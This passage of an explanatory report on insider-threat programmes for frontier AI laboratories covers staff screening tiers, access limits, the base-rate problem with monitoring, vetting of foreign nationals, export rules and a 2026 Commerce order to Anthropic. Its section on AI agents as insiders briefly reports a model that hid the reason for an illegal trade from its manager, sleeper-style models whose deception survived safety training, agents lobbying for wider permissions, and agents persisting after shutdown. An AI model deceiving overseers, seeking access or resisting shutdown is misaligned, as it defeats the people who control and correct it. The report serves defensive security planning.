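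The core team needs supervision too. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a study of security failures for managers of nuclear sites, cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia, worked in FBI counterintelligence. A laboratory should therefore put its investigators in the group it screens and monitors most closely, and have someone outside the team review their searches.

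The Frontier Model Forum's shorter list for AI companies includes monitoring and the two-administrator rule, as well as narrow access rights, up-to-date records of who can reach what, labels on sensitive data, and training that encourages colleagues to hold each other to account. The list is a reasonable start, but it leaves out staff screening and departures.

### Ranking jobs and screening the people in them

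The programme starts with a list of what the laboratory most needs to protect and who can reach it. In Gardner and colleagues' approach, the team then works out how each person could use their access to cause damage. How much damage someone could do often has little to do with seniority. An administrator who manages encryption keys can do far more harm than the head of marketing, and a contractor who maintains the building's cooling may be able to enter rooms that most researchers never see.

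The Security Level 5 Task Force's draft turns such a ranking into five "sensitivity levels", SenL-1 to SenL-5. The laboratory gives every post a level based on the post's access to the most capable models and to critical security systems, and reviews the levels at least once a year. Outside developers who work on the laboratory's systems also get a level.

| Level | Screening | What the person agrees to |
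|---|---|---|
| SenL-1: ordinary office access | Background disclosure form, with a new check every 18 months | A non-disclosure agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | The same form | The same |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the person and with referees | Also to follow the two-person rule and give notice of travel |
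| SenL-5: custodians of model weights | The form and interviews, with a new check every 13 months | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The form, a "Private SF-86", asks for disclosures similar to those in the SF-86, the long questionnaire that the US government gives to people who need a security clearance. The laboratory may check these disclosures only against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. Interviews at the top two levels are meant to test character and reliability, which are hard to judge from documents.

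New checks become slightly more frequent with each higher level. Over five years, a person at the lowest level would go through three and a custodian four. A move to a more sensitive post or a worrying result from monitoring also triggers a check. The levels differ more in how closely the laboratory watches people. At the bottom two levels, it looks for criminal records from time to time and audits accounts, while at the top it intensively monitors what custodians do inside the restricted systems.

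The draft requires a lot from staff at the lowest level. A recruiter with ordinary office access fills in the same kind of form as a custodian, although the recruiter can do much less damage. The completed forms would also give a foreign intelligence service a useful list of weaknesses, so the laboratory would have to guard them almost as carefully as its research. A shorter form for the lowest level would reduce this risk with little downside.

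California's ban on non-compete clauses may make the restrictions on departing custodians hard to enforce. The SL5 Task Force also acknowledges that private screening has limits. Its later online text, *Personnel Screening*, offers a formal partnership with the government as an alternative to the private screening levels and calls vetting at the highest levels an active area of research.

Even a government investigation can miss a spy. Bunn and Sagan point out that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Screening at recruitment also cannot reveal plans that people form later. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

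### Limiting what one person can do

Because screening can fail, the laboratory has to limit the damage that a trusted person can do. Under the rule of "least privilege", people get only the access their current work requires. This is easier to apply when someone joins than to maintain, because employees who change teams often keep their old permissions. Expiry dates help, because people then have to ask to renew their access, and administrators don't have to remember to remove it.

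The laboratory also requires two-person authorisation for the most damaging actions, such as copying model weights. It relies on this control because, according to the draft, private vetting is a weak defence against sophisticated adversaries.

The rule fails if an insider finds an accomplice, and some do. Conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, yet in a survey of nuclear security experts nobody considered a group of insiders a highly credible threat. Coercion can also produce two cooperative insiders. The vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland needed two managers to open it, and in 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage and left with £26 million. (A court later acquitted one of the managers of being a willing participant.)

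Besides rotating approvers, a laboratory can delay large transfers, which gives a threatened employee time to call for help. It can also give approvers a discreet way to signal that they are acting under threat. A good background check does not protect against coercion, because an honest person may well comply to save their family.

### Why most alarms are false

Monitoring addresses the harm that access limits don't prevent. The laboratory records what people do on its systems, establishes what is normal for each role, and uses software to flag large departures from it. Records from outside the computer system also matter. In Carnegie Mellon's collection, email was the most common way of taking data out, with 141 incidents, but paper accounted for 80 and conversation for 42.

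The software has to find very few people among very many. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 staff, of whom five intend serious harm. Its monitoring flags 80 per cent of harmful insiders and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else, which would be an impressive performance. It then flags four of the five insiders and about 50 of the 4,995 innocent employees. The chance that a flagged person is guilty is

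(5 × 0.8) / (5 × 0.8 + 4,995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.07

or about four in 54. An investigator who treated every flag as proof would be wrong 93 per cent of the time.

The workload is also a problem. If one person needs a week to investigate each flag, 54 flags will take that person about a year. If the 1 per cent error rate applies every month, and errors in different months are independent, about 11 per cent of innocent staff, or roughly 570 people, will come under suspicion at least once a year.

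Now suppose that only 100 employees can access the model weights, and the laboratory focuses its monitoring on them. The result depends on whether the harmful insiders are among the 100.

| Group under monitoring | Harmful insiders in the group | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 100 people, with insiders no more common than elsewhere | 0.1 on average | 0.08 | 1 | 7% |
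| 100 people, with all five insiders among them | 5 | 4 | 1 | 81% |

Limiting access to 100 people leaves the team with one false alarm instead of 50, so it can investigate properly and treat the flagged person fairly. The team could also make the software more sensitive, because even a 10 per cent error rate would produce only ten false alarms. Limiting access does not necessarily make each alarm more reliable, though. If insider threats are as rare among the 100 as in the rest of the company, a flagged person is still probably innocent.

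The larger benefit is that most harmful insiders can no longer reach the weights. If access is unrelated to intentions, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that any of the five is among the 100. A spy who seeks out a sensitive job raises that chance, and the last row of the table shows the extreme case. Monitoring works well in that case because the harmful insiders are concentrated among the people the laboratory monitors.

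Another remedy is to require a second sign before opening an investigation. If the second check were as accurate as the first and fully independent of it, the two together would flag about 3.2 guilty and 0.5 innocent people on average, so 86 per cent of those flagged would be guilty. However, they would catch only 64 per cent of insiders. Real signs are also rarely independent. A researcher preparing a model for release, for example, may innocently trigger both checks by working through the night and moving far more data than usual.

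False alarms also wear down the people who answer them. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. The sensors worked, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and according to Bunn and Sagan the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them.

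AI may help by comparing more records than human analysts can. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a report on nuclear sites by the US government research centre PNNL, suggests that AI could help with round-the-clock monitoring and with finding patterns across several systems. The report also notes that the warning signs are subtle and the data scarce. A laboratory with five harmful insiders, most of them unknown, would have almost no data from which software could learn to recognise the next one.

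### From an alarm to a decision

Since most alarms are false, an analyst should first look for an innocent explanation. Suppose the software flags a researcher who has opened 40 times as many files as usual. The analyst checks whether the researcher has joined a new project or is moving data for the team, which will settle most cases without anyone learning the researcher's name. If no explanation turns up, the analyst writes down the reason for concern. The core team asks for personnel and building records only after a lawyer has agreed to open a case.

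If the concern is serious, the team can suspend access to the most sensitive systems while it investigates. The draft lists suspension among the protective actions that signs of risk should trigger. Because a suspension is easy to reverse, it can rest on weaker evidence than a dismissal. Gardner and colleagues want the plan to set a time limit for every step and state in advance who has the authority to decide. They also advise investigators to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt.

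Many cases will end in something milder than punishment. An employee in debt may need financial help, and one who broke a rule through ignorance may need training. Gardner and colleagues say that most programmes should aim to keep trusted people on the right path. Staff will probably report their worries about a co-worker more readily if reports usually lead to help.

Organisations often miss obvious warning signs. Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers to colleagues for several years before he killed 13 people at the Fort Hood base in 2009. Bunn and Sagan explain that nobody stopped him because removing an officer took a lot of work, the army was short of psychiatrists, and his superiors knew he would soon transfer to another base. Detailed files on him also stayed at each base, and only positive reports followed him. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew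 about his emails to a foreign extremist, but each thought the other was watching him.

The same could happen in a company that competes hard for talent. A manager who worries about a brilliant researcher has a strong incentive to let them move to another team without reporting the concern. To prevent this, the laboratory should make one named person responsible for each open case, keep the record when the employee changes teams, and make reporting easy enough that a busy manager will do it.

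### Handling departures

Dismissal and resignation are the most common sources of stress recorded in Carnegie Mellon's collection, with 375 and 245 incidents respectively. The next most common, a change of position within the organisation, has 55. But staff often move between AI laboratories, so a resignation is weak evidence that someone is dangerous. It is sensible to follow the same procedure for everyone.

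Gardner and colleagues provide a checklist for when someone leaves: the organisation closes the person's accounts, recovers their devices, repeats the confidentiality rules, changes any shared passwords they knew and tells colleagues that they have left. One company missed an administrator account when it dismissed its director of information technology. About a month later he used the account to delete roughly 1,000 files from the company's web server.

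A laboratory should also reduce an employee's access as soon as they resign. When a research scientist at a chemical company gave notice, the company examined his laptop, as it usually did with departing employees, and then gave it back. The next day he copied more than 500 documents from it to an external drive. The company found out before he could share them, but it could have prevented the copying by keeping the laptop.

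The checklist also calls for reviewing the person's activity for at least 30 days before and after departure, and for 90 days if the records exist. This is too short for people with the most sensitive access. Linwei Ding's main series of uploads from Google ended almost eight months before he resigned, so a 90-day review would have missed it. A laboratory could keep several years of logs for its custodians and senior engineers, and search all of a person's logs when they leave.

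### What is known about preventing insider harm?

Very little of this advice rests on strong evidence. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach people who manage AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) describe the field as immature and say that many of its practices are supported by only limited evidence. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, a review of 35 years of social-science research, reports progress on some kinds of insider threat but also significant gaps.

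Bunn and Sagan examined notable security failures, including assassinations by bodyguards and the anthrax letters of 2001. These cases show how a safeguard can fail, but not how often, because the study did not include comparable organisations where nothing went wrong. Most of the cases also come from armies, intelligence services and nuclear sites, which employ different kinds of people from an AI company and have different powers over them.

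Studies of warning signs have a similar weakness. Bunn and Sagan cite research on sabotage of computer systems in which 97 per cent of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand, and 92 per cent of the cases followed a setback at work such as a demotion or dismissal. These figures do not show how many harmless employees also worried their colleagues or suffered a setback. If one in ten did, the 5,000-person laboratory would have about 500 harmless employees with a warning sign and five real insiders, so only about 1 per cent of the people with a sign would be guilty.

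There is some evidence that treating staff well reduces harm. Gardner and colleagues report a study of three disgruntled insiders, all of whom felt unsupported by their organisation, although two were still on fairly good terms with their co-workers. They also report a survey of organisations that run insider risk programmes, in which computer misuse was less frequent where staff felt better supported. However, the survey had only 23 responses and could not show which came first, as organisations with few problems may find it easier to support their staff.

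Testing a programme could provide better evidence, but realistic tests are hard to run. Staff who know about a test behave differently, and secret tests can put people at risk. The testers may also cheat. For years, the contractor that guarded Y-12 told its officers in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. It received top scores and $2.2 million in bonuses.

An AI laboratory can run some security tests more easily than a nuclear site can, because it does not have to simulate an armed attack. It could ask a trusted engineer to try to copy a worthless file labelled as model weights, then see whether the access controls stop the attempt and how long the team takes to respond. This would not test whether screening picks out the right people.

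The weak evidence is a reason to spend first on measures that don't depend on predicting anyone's character, such as narrow access to files. Nobody has measured how much theft narrow access prevents in AI laboratories either, but a person who cannot open a file will have trouble copying it. Treating staff decently is also worthwhile, because it costs little and does good even if its effect on security is small. The case for intensively monitoring the whole workforce is much weaker.

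### What happens to honest employees?

Nearly everyone an insider threat programme monitors is innocent, so its side effects fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. In a Carnegie Mellon survey, specialists who run such programmes worried that controls would infringe employees' rights, reduce productivity, undermine trust and drive good people away.

The General Data Protection Regulation limits how a laboratory can monitor staff in the European Union. Employers may collect personal data only for a stated purpose, and only as much as that purpose needs, so a laboratory cannot simply feed every personnel file into its monitoring software. Gardner and colleagues recommend an assessment of the privacy risks, legal review at every stage, and confidentiality until investigators have substantiated an accusation. Employees should also know what the laboratory monitors and what stays private.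 A laboratory could go further by hiding names from analysts until a lawyer approves a case, and by deleting the records of people it has cleared after a fixed time.

Deletion makes it harder to spot a pattern that develops over years, as the Hasan case shows. One compromise is to keep logs of access to model weights for a long time, because the weights are the company's most valuable property, and to delete notes about people's moods or finances soon after a case closes.

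Trust is harder to protect with rules. Gardner and colleagues think organisations should rely more on encouragement where work depends on creativity and competitors are eager to hire the staff, as is the case in AI laboratories. Bunn and Sagan recommend a complaints process that leads to action, recognition for good work, and firmness with bullying bosses. They also want organisations to find and abolish pointless security rules, and cite one expert's estimate that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are useless or harmful. Dropping such rules gives researchers more reason to believe that the remaining ones matter.

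Discrimination is a particular danger because political attention has focused on foreign staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report that US officials had considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, until the industry objected. Nationality is almost useless as a warning sign. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees, of whom 2,000 are foreign, and three of its five harmful insiders are foreign. Foreign staff would be more than twice as likely as their colleagues to be harmful insiders, but 1,997 of the 2,000 would be innocent.

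Suspicion can do lasting harm to the person suspected. US prosecutors accused Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, of stealing weapons designs to share with China. They never proved it, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment. Fear of seeming prejudiced can also do harm, as when it made some officers hesitate to discipline Hasan, a Muslim, for his statements. Both dangers are reasons to base rules on conduct. A laboratory could require everyone at a given level to report certain foreign contacts, whatever their nationality. It could also regularly compare how often it investigates different groups and how many of those investigations prove justified.

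Whistleblowers pose the most awkward problem. Monitoring software may not distinguish a thief from a safety researcher who collects documents to show a regulator that a model is dangerous. Managers could also use the programme to find and punish critics. The disputed dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI gives staff some reason to worry about this.

Gardner and colleagues want confidential reporting channels that work closely with the programme, so that the programme doesn't discourage legitimate whistleblowers or monitor them inappropriately. But close cooperation could expose a whistleblower to the people they fear. It would be safer for an ombudsman who reports to the board to receive complaints and tell the core team only what it needs to know. The laboratory could also rule that contact with a regulator, a lawyer or the ombudsman never counts as a warning sign, and require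 a lawyer from outside the security department to approve any investigation of someone who has recently raised a concern.

These protections can also prevent insider harm. An administrator at a messaging company found a flaw in its email service and told the managers, who did nothing. Six months after resigning, he used an account the company had forgotten to close to tell 5,600 customers about the flaw. The emails crashed the servers, and the company soon went out of business. If the managers had fixed the flaw when he reported it, he would have had nothing to reveal.

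### AI agents with the access of an employee

AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, now do some of the work in a laboratory. An agent that writes research code may be able to read private repositories, start experiments and send messages. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person".

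An AI system can be compared with a human insider on the features that distinguish one insider from another, such as access, skill, concealment and the influence of outsiders. An attacker may plant instructions in a document that an agent will read, much as a foreign service may recruit an employee. An agent's behaviour may change when it encounters new data or when developers alter its instructions, just as an employee may become disaffected after years of good work. Employees and agents both tend to accumulate access over time.

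Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, written for the US government in June 2026, argues that a model with the wrong goals can pose a risk that is in practice indistinguishable from a human insider's. It says existing insider programmes have not adapted, and recommends evaluating models before deployment and monitoring them afterwards.

A laboratory needs the same restrictions on an AI agent's access whether or not the agent has any loyalty to betray. Martin and Mercer doubt that language models deceive people in the way a liar does. They describe an experiment in which a model traded shares on an illegal tip and then hid the reason from its manager, and they think its training and instructions can explain this without any human-like intent.

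Some parts of the programme carry over easily to AI agents. Each agent should have its own identity. If it uses an engineer's login, nobody will be able to tell from the logs which of the two copied a file. Its permissions should cover only the current task and expire when the task ends. The Frontier Model Forum already applies least privilege to software as well as to people. The logs should record which version of the model acted, on whose instructions, and what it did. Requests for more access should go through the usual approval process, since Martin and Mercer warn that an agent might persuade an administrator that it needs wider permissions to do its job.

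Monitoring an agent is also easier to justify than monitoring an employee. An agent has no private life, so the laboratory can record everything it does, provided the laboratory protects any personal information about employees in those records. A false alarm does less harm, because the team can pause an agent for an hour without damaging anyone's reputation. The team can therefore respond to much weaker signs of a threat.

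Martin and Mercer suggest that a team with enough resources might screen a model in a day, far less time than it takes to get to know a person, because automated tests run quickly and models don't get fatigued. But a good test result may not last. They cite experiments in which researchers trained models to behave differently from a certain date, and some of the deception survived later safety training. A new version of the model or a major change to its instructions should therefore count as a new recruit, which would mean rescreening far more often than every 13 months.

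Unlike employees, copies of an AI model also share any harmful tendency. If each of 5,000 employees independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a harmful insider, the laboratory should expect about five. If a single model has a 0.1 per cent chance of a harmful tendency, probably none of its 5,000 copies will have it, but there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all of them will. Two copies of one model should therefore never count as the two people in two-person authorisation. An agent and the engineer who directs it should not count either, because the engineer could tell the agent to approve.

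Laws and contracts offer little protection against an AI agent. It has no career to lose and cannot go to prison, and Martin and Mercer note that nobody has settled who is accountable for what it does. A named employee should therefore answer for each agent's permissions. An agent can also do a great deal of damage before a human investigator has read the first alert, so the laboratory has to rely more on automatic limits on what an agent can copy, delete or send than it would for a person.

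Departures are another difference, though perhaps a smaller one than Martin and Mercer supposed. They thought it unlikely that a model would turn hostile because its operators were about to retire it, or go on causing harm afterwards. In October 2026, however, guidance from US agencies included agents that persist after an attempted shutdown. A laboratory that retires an agent should therefore treat it like a departing administrator by revoking every credential, ending every running process and checking the logs for unauthorised accounts or copies. The task force's draft treats misaligned models as a distinct insider threat, but its first version contains no measures specifically for them.

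## How deeply can a laboratory vet its staff, including foreign nationals?

A private employer screening a candidate relies on what the person discloses, what referees will say, and what it can find in public records or buy from a screening company. The US government can look much further when it investigates someone for a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. A RAND guide to the process covers concerns about foreign contacts and travel, finances, police records, drug use, mental health and personal associations. A laboratory could use the Security Level 5 Task Force's "Private SF-86" to ask about much the same things, but it would have a harder time checking the answers.

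| | Private employer | Government clearance investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Court records and screening reports, within limits that vary by state | Criminal databases, before and after the decision |
| Finances | What the person discloses, and commercial reports where the law allows | Financial databases, before and after the decision |
| Links to a foreign intelligence service | Interviews and public sources | The government's own intelligence |
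| A lie on the questionnaire | Usually grounds for dismissal | A federal crime |
| Who is eligible | Anyone the employer wants to hire | US citizens with a government sponsor and a need for classified information |

A laboratory can't simply apply for clearances for all its staff. According to another RAND guide, applicants must need classified information for their official duties and have a US agency as a sponsor. Most research at a laboratory involves no classified information.

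The third row of the table matters most to a laboratory worried about foreign states. An intelligence service that spends years preparing a recruit can supply the clean record, plausible career and friendly referees that a private employer checks for. The government may know something the service cannot fake, such as the identity of the officer who meets the recruit.

Thiergart and colleagues describe their five tiers of screening as the strongest a private company can feasibly carry out, but they list whether this is enough for SL5 as an open question. Nobody knows how many agents of the most capable states have passed a private background check, so the answer has to rely on judgement.

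They suggest three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, and new legislation. They don't resolve how to screen foreign citizens and staff in offices abroad to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring after hiring that their draft relies on.

### Legal limits on private checks

Most frontier laboratories are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies if an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background. According to Just Security, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission, and let them request a copy of the report.

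The first two duties do little harm to security, since applicants for a government clearance also know they are being investigated. The duty to give the candidate a copy causes the difficulty. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the act can prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

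Giving candidates the right to a copy of their vetting report protects honest ones from mistakes, but it also helps the few dishonest ones. If a report links a candidate to a former supervisor who now works for a foreign military laboratory, an innocent candidate could explain that the two hadn't spoken for ten years, or that the investigator had confused two people with the same name. A real agent would learn which connection had aroused suspicion, and the foreign service could hide any such connection in its next recruit.

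Just Security proposes that Congress override these procedural rules only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. That would be a modest change if the list of jobs stayed short. A candidate who could no longer see the report would still need a way to challenge errors, perhaps through an independent reviewer with access to the whole file.

Other rules restrict when an employer may ask a question. Mitch and colleagues note that California forbids questions about criminal history on initial job applications, so that people with old convictions are considered fairly. A laboratory can still do its checks later in the hiring process.

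Anti-discrimination law limits what a laboratory may do with the answers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also restricts discrimination by citizenship status, though this part does not protect people on temporary work visas. A laboratory could therefore decline to sponsor visas for anyone, but it would risk a lawsuit if it sponsored Canadians and turned away equally qualified Chinese applicants. Both laws make exceptions for certain federal security requirements, but not for a company's own distrust of a nationality.

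### How much do laboratories depend on foreign researchers?

A rule about foreign staff would affect many of the people who do frontier research. Just Security cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a talent tracker from the think tank MacroPolo, in which 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

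Neither figure measures how many people a ban on foreign staff would exclude. The 70 per cent includes immigrants who have become US citizens and Americans who studied abroad, and conference authors are a different group from laboratory employees. The laboratories do not publish their own numbers. But if only half of that 70 per cent were foreign nationals, a laboratory with a typical mix would lose about a third of its leading researchers under a ban.

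### Deemed exports and technology control plans

Nationality matters under US export law. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the Export Administration Regulations treat the release as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. For example, showing a controlled chip design to a foreign colleague in a San Francisco office can be a deemed export. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens or permanent residents.

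Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have dealt with deemed exports for decades by writing technology control plans, which set out who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the regulations, looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

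A laboratory has to adapt such a plan because its models can produce controlled information on request. An aerospace firm can keep a drawing in a restricted folder and record who opens it. But a researcher who tests whether an unreleased model can help with a chemical weapon may receive controlled information that was never stored in a folder. Just Security therefore recommends that laboratories log what staff type into internal models and what the models return. Those logs will contain the most sensitive answers, so the plan should restrict access to them too.

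Just Security also recommends matching the depth of vetting to each person's access. The table applies this to three employees of a hypothetical laboratory.

| Employee | Access | Vetting | Export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, French citizen | Released models only | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people | Unlikely to matter in ordinary work |
| Researcher, Chinese citizen | Runs hacking tests on an unreleased model | Also a review of foreign travel, contacts and business ties | May need a licence for tests that could produce controlled technology |
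| Engineer, US citizen | Can copy the raw model weights | Also a detailed questionnaire, a review of finances and foreign influence, and continuous checks | No deemed export, because the engineer is a citizen |

The American engineer gets the most thorough vetting because they could do the most damage. The laboratory can borrow criteria such as foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability from the government's guidelines for deciding on clearances.

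Employing a Chinese researcher involves the most paperwork. Some exceptions let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers China. Each licence application concerns one person and includes a résumé, which BIS uses to assess the risk that the technology will reach people who are not authorised to have it. BIS can require safeguards in the control plan as a condition of approval. Until BIS decides, the laboratory must keep the researcher away from the controlled work.

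Some tests may be off limits to the researcher altogether. Military technology comes under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the government's policy is to deny ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. Since a laboratory can't always predict which rules a model's answer will fall under, it would probably have somebody else run tests designed to elicit weapons information. The researcher could still use the same model for other work.

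If the French designer moves to the team that manages the weights, the laboratory should finish vetting the designer to the engineer's level before it grants the new access. It must also decide whether export rules cover the weights, which is uncertain. The US government extended export controls to some model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

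### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either product, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

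None of the reasons that officials gave in public concerned the conduct of Anthropic's staff. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department had acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), identified the company as Amazon. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that less capable models could do the same.

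Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both products for everyone, and its foreign employees lost access too. On 26 June Lutnick allowed those employees to use Mythos 5 again without a licence, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not exempt them for Fable 5, so for four days they still needed a licence for that version, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. Lutnick lifted the controls on both products on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

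The law firm Mayer Brown considered the order unprecedented. If Lutnick was targeting the model itself, the department was treating an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal authority. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

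A technology control plan would have helped Anthropic identify its foreign staff quickly and block their access, but it would not have entitled those staff to keep working. The commitments to the government that Anthropic published on 30 June cover testing before release, sharing information about safeguards, joint research and a common industry standard, but do not mention staff vetting. Lutnick's decision applied only to these two products, so a laboratory preparing its next model still can't be sure that its foreign researchers will be able to use it.

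### Could the government do the vetting?

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help. It could extend security clearances to laboratory staff in sensitive jobs even if they don't work on a federal contract, but only US citizens would qualify. It could carry out parts of a clearance investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence agencies, and share the findings with the laboratory. This might work for foreign nationals, though the government would need new legal authority. Or laboratories could submit names to an agency, which would check them against security databases and return a pass or fail.

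The US government has done the third kind of check for other industries, and Mitch and colleagues list two programmes. One, which has since expired, checked workers and visitors at chemical plants against a terrorism watchlist and found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. The other still checks the identity, criminal record and possible terrorist links of people who work in ports.

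These precedents are useful for the paperwork but offer little guidance on the threat laboratories face. A terrorism watchlist would have had no reason to include someone like Linwei Ding, who took Google's files to build his own company. A laboratory would need checks against counterintelligence records, which are more sensitive and often less conclusive. Mitch and colleagues also warn that databases can wrongly flag people because of old or incomplete records, and that checks aimed at spies and terrorists may miss people who are careless or greedy. The agency that investigates people for clearances already had a substantial backlog in 2025, and vetting laboratory staff would add to it.

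President Trump offered AI companies some help with vetting a week before Lutnick's letter. He issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help the agencies may provide.

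The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026, and it is unclear whether any laboratory has received help with vetting since then. Trump did not require the agencies to include vetting in their partnerships or to announce the partnerships, so a laboratory could have received help without public notice. The memorandum leaves existing law in place, and Mitch and colleagues thought tailored investigations of people without clearances would need a new legal basis. An agency could still share a warning about a particular foreign recruitment scheme, which would help a laboratory ask better questions.

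If the government started vetting laboratory staff, it could keep the sensitive evidence and give the laboratory only a recommendation. According to Just Security, this could reduce the conflict with ICRAA. But withholding the evidence would make mistakes harder to correct, because neither the candidate nor the employer could examine it. A right of appeal to someone outside the investigating agency would reduce that danger.

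### Should nationality count against a candidate?

Several Trump administration officials have called AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a national security vulnerability and alleged that some of these employees pass secrets to Beijing, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The arguments for taking nationality into account are serious. A government can pressure an employee's relatives who still live under its control, and Chinese law obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work. American investigators will struggle to verify a childhood and career in a country whose authorities won't cooperate. Nationality is also easy to establish, while a review of someone's contacts depends partly on honest answers.

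Some foreign employees face pressures that most Americans don't, but these arguments are not evidence that many give in, so nationality remains a poor guide to any one person. A nationality rule also misses citizens who work for another country. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen and former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars for passing on private information about critics of the kingdom. Checking for unexplained money would have had a better chance of catching him than checking his nationality.

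Just Security favors judging people by their contacts and conduct. One ITAR provision offers a model. Under it, nationality alone does not bar a person from access to military technology, and a company may instead screen foreign employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties.

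This is fairer than a ban, but it doesn't remove nationality from the decision. A Chinese researcher who visits her parents every year has both regular travel and continuing contact with Chinese citizens, so a reviewer who applied the criteria mechanically would flag almost everyone with family in China. Reviewers should give much more weight to a hidden consulting contract or an unexplained payment than to family visits. People can also conceal the ties that matter most, as Ding did when he had a colleague scan his badge while he was in China.

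Laboratories already seem to expect foreign intelligence services to approach staff of any background. In one scenario from OpenAI's training, according to the Journal, a spy befriends an employee who is at a San Francisco playground with a child, then begins to ask about work. An American employee could be targeted this way as easily as a foreign national.

The main argument against excluding foreigners is that they would take their skills elsewhere. Just Security points out that China recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming, including leading scientists with no ties to the country, and that Xi Jinping has set a national goal of gaining an advantage in competing for talent by 2035. Just Security does not estimate how many researchers would leave the United States if laboratories excluded them. Some would presumably move to universities, companies in Europe or less sensitive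 jobs.

Excluding foreign nationals could also damage security directly. If a new rule forces out an experienced foreign researcher, the laboratory loses much of its ability to notice when a foreign intelligence service approaches that person. The researcher still knows the laboratory's methods and has a new reason to offer that knowledge to a competitor.

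## Why do managers hold back on security, and what changes their minds?

Strict vetting, compartmentalized access and two-person approval all slow research, and the managers who decide on these measures also have to deliver the next model. They may hold back on security even if they take theft seriously, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company.

### Whose losses count?

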